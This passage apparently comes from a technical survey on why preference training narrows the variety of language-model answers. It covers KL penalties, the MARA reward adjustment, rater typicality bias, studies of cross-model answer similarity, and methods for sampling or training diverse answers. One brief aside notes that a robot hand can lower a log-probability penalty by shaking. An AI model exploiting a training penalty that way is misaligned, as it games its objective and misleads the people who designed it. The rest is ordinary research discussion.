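| 0.1 | 90% | 96.1% | 76.8% |
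| 0.01 | 90% | over 99.99% | 0.04% |

If the rewards are equal, the model keeps the reference model's imbalance at every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer reply more common. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward has a large effect on how often each reply appears. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that β is often about 0.001, and a reward difference of 0.1 then multiplies the ratio of the two replies' probabilities by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. When the religious reply earns 0.1 more, the two are equally likely only at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046, and almost every answer is religious when β is well below that.

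*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but it defines collapse much more narrowly. It shows that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. At β = 0.01, with the secular reply ahead by 0.1, the religious reply meets that condition with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, so raters would almost never see it.

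GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across many values of β and several seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model already preferred. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, unless the reference model hardly ever answered 2. The formula describes the result of perfect training, and real training can reduce variety further.

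Sinha and colleagues trace collapse to expected return itself. They argue that the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse, so designers have to tune it carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β can drive it towards fewer and fewer valid answers, making it less varied than the reference model.

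### Raising the reward for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely in theory:

1. Sample a batch of answers and pick out those whose reward reaches a threshold.
2. Among these, find the answer z that the reference model is most likely to give.
3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
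4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

Suppose both replies about loss have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. The secular reply's reward stays at 1, and the religious reply's rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 9 = 1.22. This bonus cancels the reference model's nine-to-one preference for the secular reply. In many MARA runs on the task with two numbers, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often.

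The results were less clear on open-ended chat. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in training. They built MARA on RLOO, a training method similar to GRPO, and tried it with the KL divergence in each direction.

| Method | Reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
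| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual direction | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, opposite direction | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased the variety of wording but not of meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose clearly in only one version, where the gain over RLOO was about twice its standard error. Similarly, in a test on drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they did not fall into more structurally distinct groups.

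This may be because MARA's bonus depends on the probability of the exact text, so a familiar idea in unusual words earns a bonus too. Penalising action log-probabilities has a similar problem, because a robot hand can lower the penalty by shaking. The chat results also come entirely from automatic scores, so they don't show whether a person would find the answers more varied.

Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the loss of diversity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026) that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a divergence that concentrates probability on part of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the target itself often has only one mode. They show that when answers earn equal rewards, reversing the direction of the KL penalty still preserves the reference model's imbalance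 between them. Removing or weakening the penalty can broaden the range of answers, but according to *SAGE* (2026) it often makes training unstable.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Raters can add to the imbalance. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports an earlier finding that raters tend to favour answers to which a language model assigns high probability, even among equally correct answers. Researchers call this *typicality bias*. Collecting more comparisons would not remove it, because a reward model that fits the raters perfectly would also learn their bias.

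GX-Chen and colleagues' formula shows how much a small bias could matter. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters' preference for typical text adds α log π_ref(y) to the reward. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a nine-to-one preference for secular replies becomes 81 to 1. Four independent replies about loss would then all be secular 95% of the time, up from 66%. If the next round of comparisons used answers from this model, raters would have fewer chances to choose a religious reply.

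This calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy and that the bias has this simple form. In practice, models do not always collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some produce more varied outputs than the data they should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Why mixing models may not help much

A designer could try to get more variety by collecting each answer from a different model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how different such answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, reporting results for 25 models in detail. They turned each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, where 1 means identical.

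The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers matched word for word. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two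 to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in only 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. There were many rarer comparisons, such as trains, glaciers and candles, and many of these came from models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

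The correction makes little difference to a rater. Four answers drawn at random from those 617 would have a 52% chance of all comparing time to a river, even though the answers came from 15 models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other requests would probably give raters more choice. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the embeddings more varied, which suggests that models can produce other answers when asked.

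### What people prefer and what models offer

Similarity between answers matters most when none of them provides what people want. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 15,000 people and 21 language models.

The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech. Each person saw 20 of these prompts and chose the one they preferred from four replies to each. One was the default reply from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one from each end of a scale and one in between.

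Most of the prompts used one of two scales that social scientists developed from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In a smaller study before the main survey, about 200 people per country could write their own preferred replies, and people differed most on these two scales. Asking people to write their own replies is a useful way to find out what a candidate set lacks.

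In the main survey, people averaged close to the middle of both scales but differed widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the same prompts and had GPT-4o, another language model, place each reply on the scales. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. To measure the overlap, they took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people were at or above both.

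The survey probably exaggerates how much individuals differ. If the prompts were split evenly between the scales, each person answered only about seven per scale. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three selected replies, their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone chose the default reply. But chance variation between people can't explain why the models' average was so far from theirs.

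### Asking for several answers at once

Raters usually see at most four answers to a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four included at least one answer with each kind of values. They sampled the answers independently at a *temperature* of 1 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token). On average, only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not consistently help. Picking tokens more randomly can change an answer's wording without changing the values it expresses.

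Their alternative is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of answer appearing in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with a prompt that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four in one reply, each answer can depend on the ones before it.

| Sets of four that include at least one | Independent answers | Answers written together |
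|---|---|---|
| Traditional answer | 15% | 60% |
| Survival answer | 30% | 53% |

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, the 15% figure would mean about a 4% chance per answer. It would then take 23 independent answers to match what one prompt achieved with four. The prompt did not mention tradition or survival, so the models could write such answers but rarely did by default.

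Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the more varied sets made preferences easier to learn. They used the prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations about values, with three sets of candidates:

- independent answers from one model, Llama-3.3-70B
- the original PRISM answers, drawn independently from 21 models
- answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together, using the new prompt

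In every set, GPT-4o picked the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers used its choices to steer two Llama models with four methods. One method only added examples to the prompt, and the others changed the models' weights. GPT-4o then compared the steered models' answers with the original models' answers. The models whose weights had changed won about 70% to 90% of the time when the candidate answers had been written together, but little more than half the time when the candidates had been written independently, even when those came from 21 models.

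The improvement covered all four kinds of values, including the secular-rational and self-expression values that the models already favoured, because raters can't show a preference in either direction when the candidate answers are too alike.

Unlike the robot-hand study, this experiment kept the prompts, the judge and the training methods the same while the candidates changed, so the new candidates almost certainly caused the improvement. But GPT-4o made every choice, based only on the value it had been told to favour. It agreed with hand-written labels on 86% of test comparisons for one scale and 78% for the other. People also care about accuracy, tone and length, so religious raters might reject a religious reply if the prompt for diverse values made it clumsy.

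Human raters chose between such answers in *Community Alignment*, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected later. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first message of each conversation, raters saw three answers written together and one default answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers. Raters also explained 44% of their choices. The dataset shows that sampling answers this way is practical on a large scale. A direct test with people would also need a matching set of independent answers, judged by similar raters.

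*Verbalized Sampling* is a prompting method that its developers proposed as a response to typicality bias. It asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, then uses those probabilities to choose among them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities."

The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this approach with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92% coverage for a small Llama model and 93% for GPT-4o. Also asking for probabilities changed these figures to 94% and 87%. Most of the benefit seems to come from requesting the answers together. The test measured coverage automatically, so it doesn't show which prompt raters would find more useful.

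### When varied answers produce disagreement

Comparing varied answers can reveal that raters want different things, which a single reward model can't represent. Jiang and colleagues collected judgements from 25 people on each item and found that people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular reply about loss and 40% prefer the religious one. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the reference model gives both replies equally often, training with β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. With β = 0.1, the model gives the secular reply 98% of the time. The 40% then almost never get the reply they prefer, even though the candidates were varied and the reward model fitted the raters perfectly. To avoid this, a designer could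 learn separate rewards for different groups or let users say what kind of reply they want.

### Training models to give varied answers

A designer who only needs varied candidates can often get them through prompting alone, which requires no training. Training becomes useful when prompts don't produce enough variety, or when the finished model should also give varied answers to its users.

One approach is to reward a whole set of answers instead of each answer separately. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026) score a set by multiplying its average reward by its diversity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In their experiments, diversity is the fraction of the set that is distinct, or 0 if every member is the same. During training, every member of a set receives the same advantage, based on how the set's score compares with those of other sets.

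For example, a model might write replies about loss in sets of four, all good enough to earn a reward of 1. A set with only secular replies scores 0, and any mix of secular and religious replies scores 0.5. A model that gives religious replies 10% of the time has an average score of 0.17, because most of its sets contain only one kind of reply. At 50% the average is 0.44, the highest possible with two kinds of reply. Ordinary training would give every set a score of 1, so it would not reward the model for giving religious replies more often.

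Multiplying average reward by diversity also means that a set containing a bad answer can score as high as a set of good ones. Suppose three of four answers are good and distinct. If the fourth is good but repeats one of them, the average reward is 1 and the diversity is 0.75. If the fourth is different but earns no reward, the two values swap and the set still scores 0.75. Hamid and colleagues want training to encourage attempts that do not succeed yet, since these may lead to new strategies. A designer preparing comparisons for raters would still need to remove the bad answers.

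They tested the method on agents that follow written instructions in small grid worlds, counting two attempts as distinct if the agent visited different rooms. In each update they formed sets of four from eight attempts, according to an earlier version of the paper. The method had a higher success rate than ordinary PPO on all five tasks. The gain was largest on the Goto task, where success rose from 46% to 80%, although REINFORCE, a simpler training method, reached 73% there. A viewer could see that two attempts visited different rooms, which is a difference in substance, but the researchers measured this automatically instead of asking people to compare the attempts. For chatbot answers, a designer would also need a rule for which answers count as distinct.

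*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the pairs of answers that a model learns from. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, it favours answers that are both good and rare. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, of which eight use a river, one uses a pickpocket and one makes no sense. The pickpocket metaphor is rare, so if it is also good enough, it can serve as the preferred answer in a training pair. The nonsensical one is equally rare but not good enough to be preferred.

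Pairs chosen this way are useful for making a model more varied, but they are not evidence of what people prefer, because the winning answer was chosen partly for its rarity. The quality check can also reintroduce typicality bias. If a reward model used for the check scores unusual answers too low, the pickpocket metaphor may never pass. The method also can't add variety if the model always writes about rivers, because there is no rare metaphor to choose.

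*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning problems with several solutions. Its method samples a group of answers, uses their rewards to set a target distribution over them, and penalises the squared difference between that target and the model's own distribution. Two equally good solutions would then have equal target probabilities, even if the model initially gave one a higher probability. The target covers only the sampled answers, so the method doesn't reward solutions the model never samples.

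All these training methods depend on how they measure the difference between answers. Hedayatian and colleagues' mathematics adapters, for example, became more varied mainly in presentation. A rule based on wording would count two metaphors comparing time to a river as different if their wording differed. Labelling each answer by what it compares time to, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, would count the second river as a repeat. Raters may care about other differences, such as whether a metaphor is comforting or bleak.
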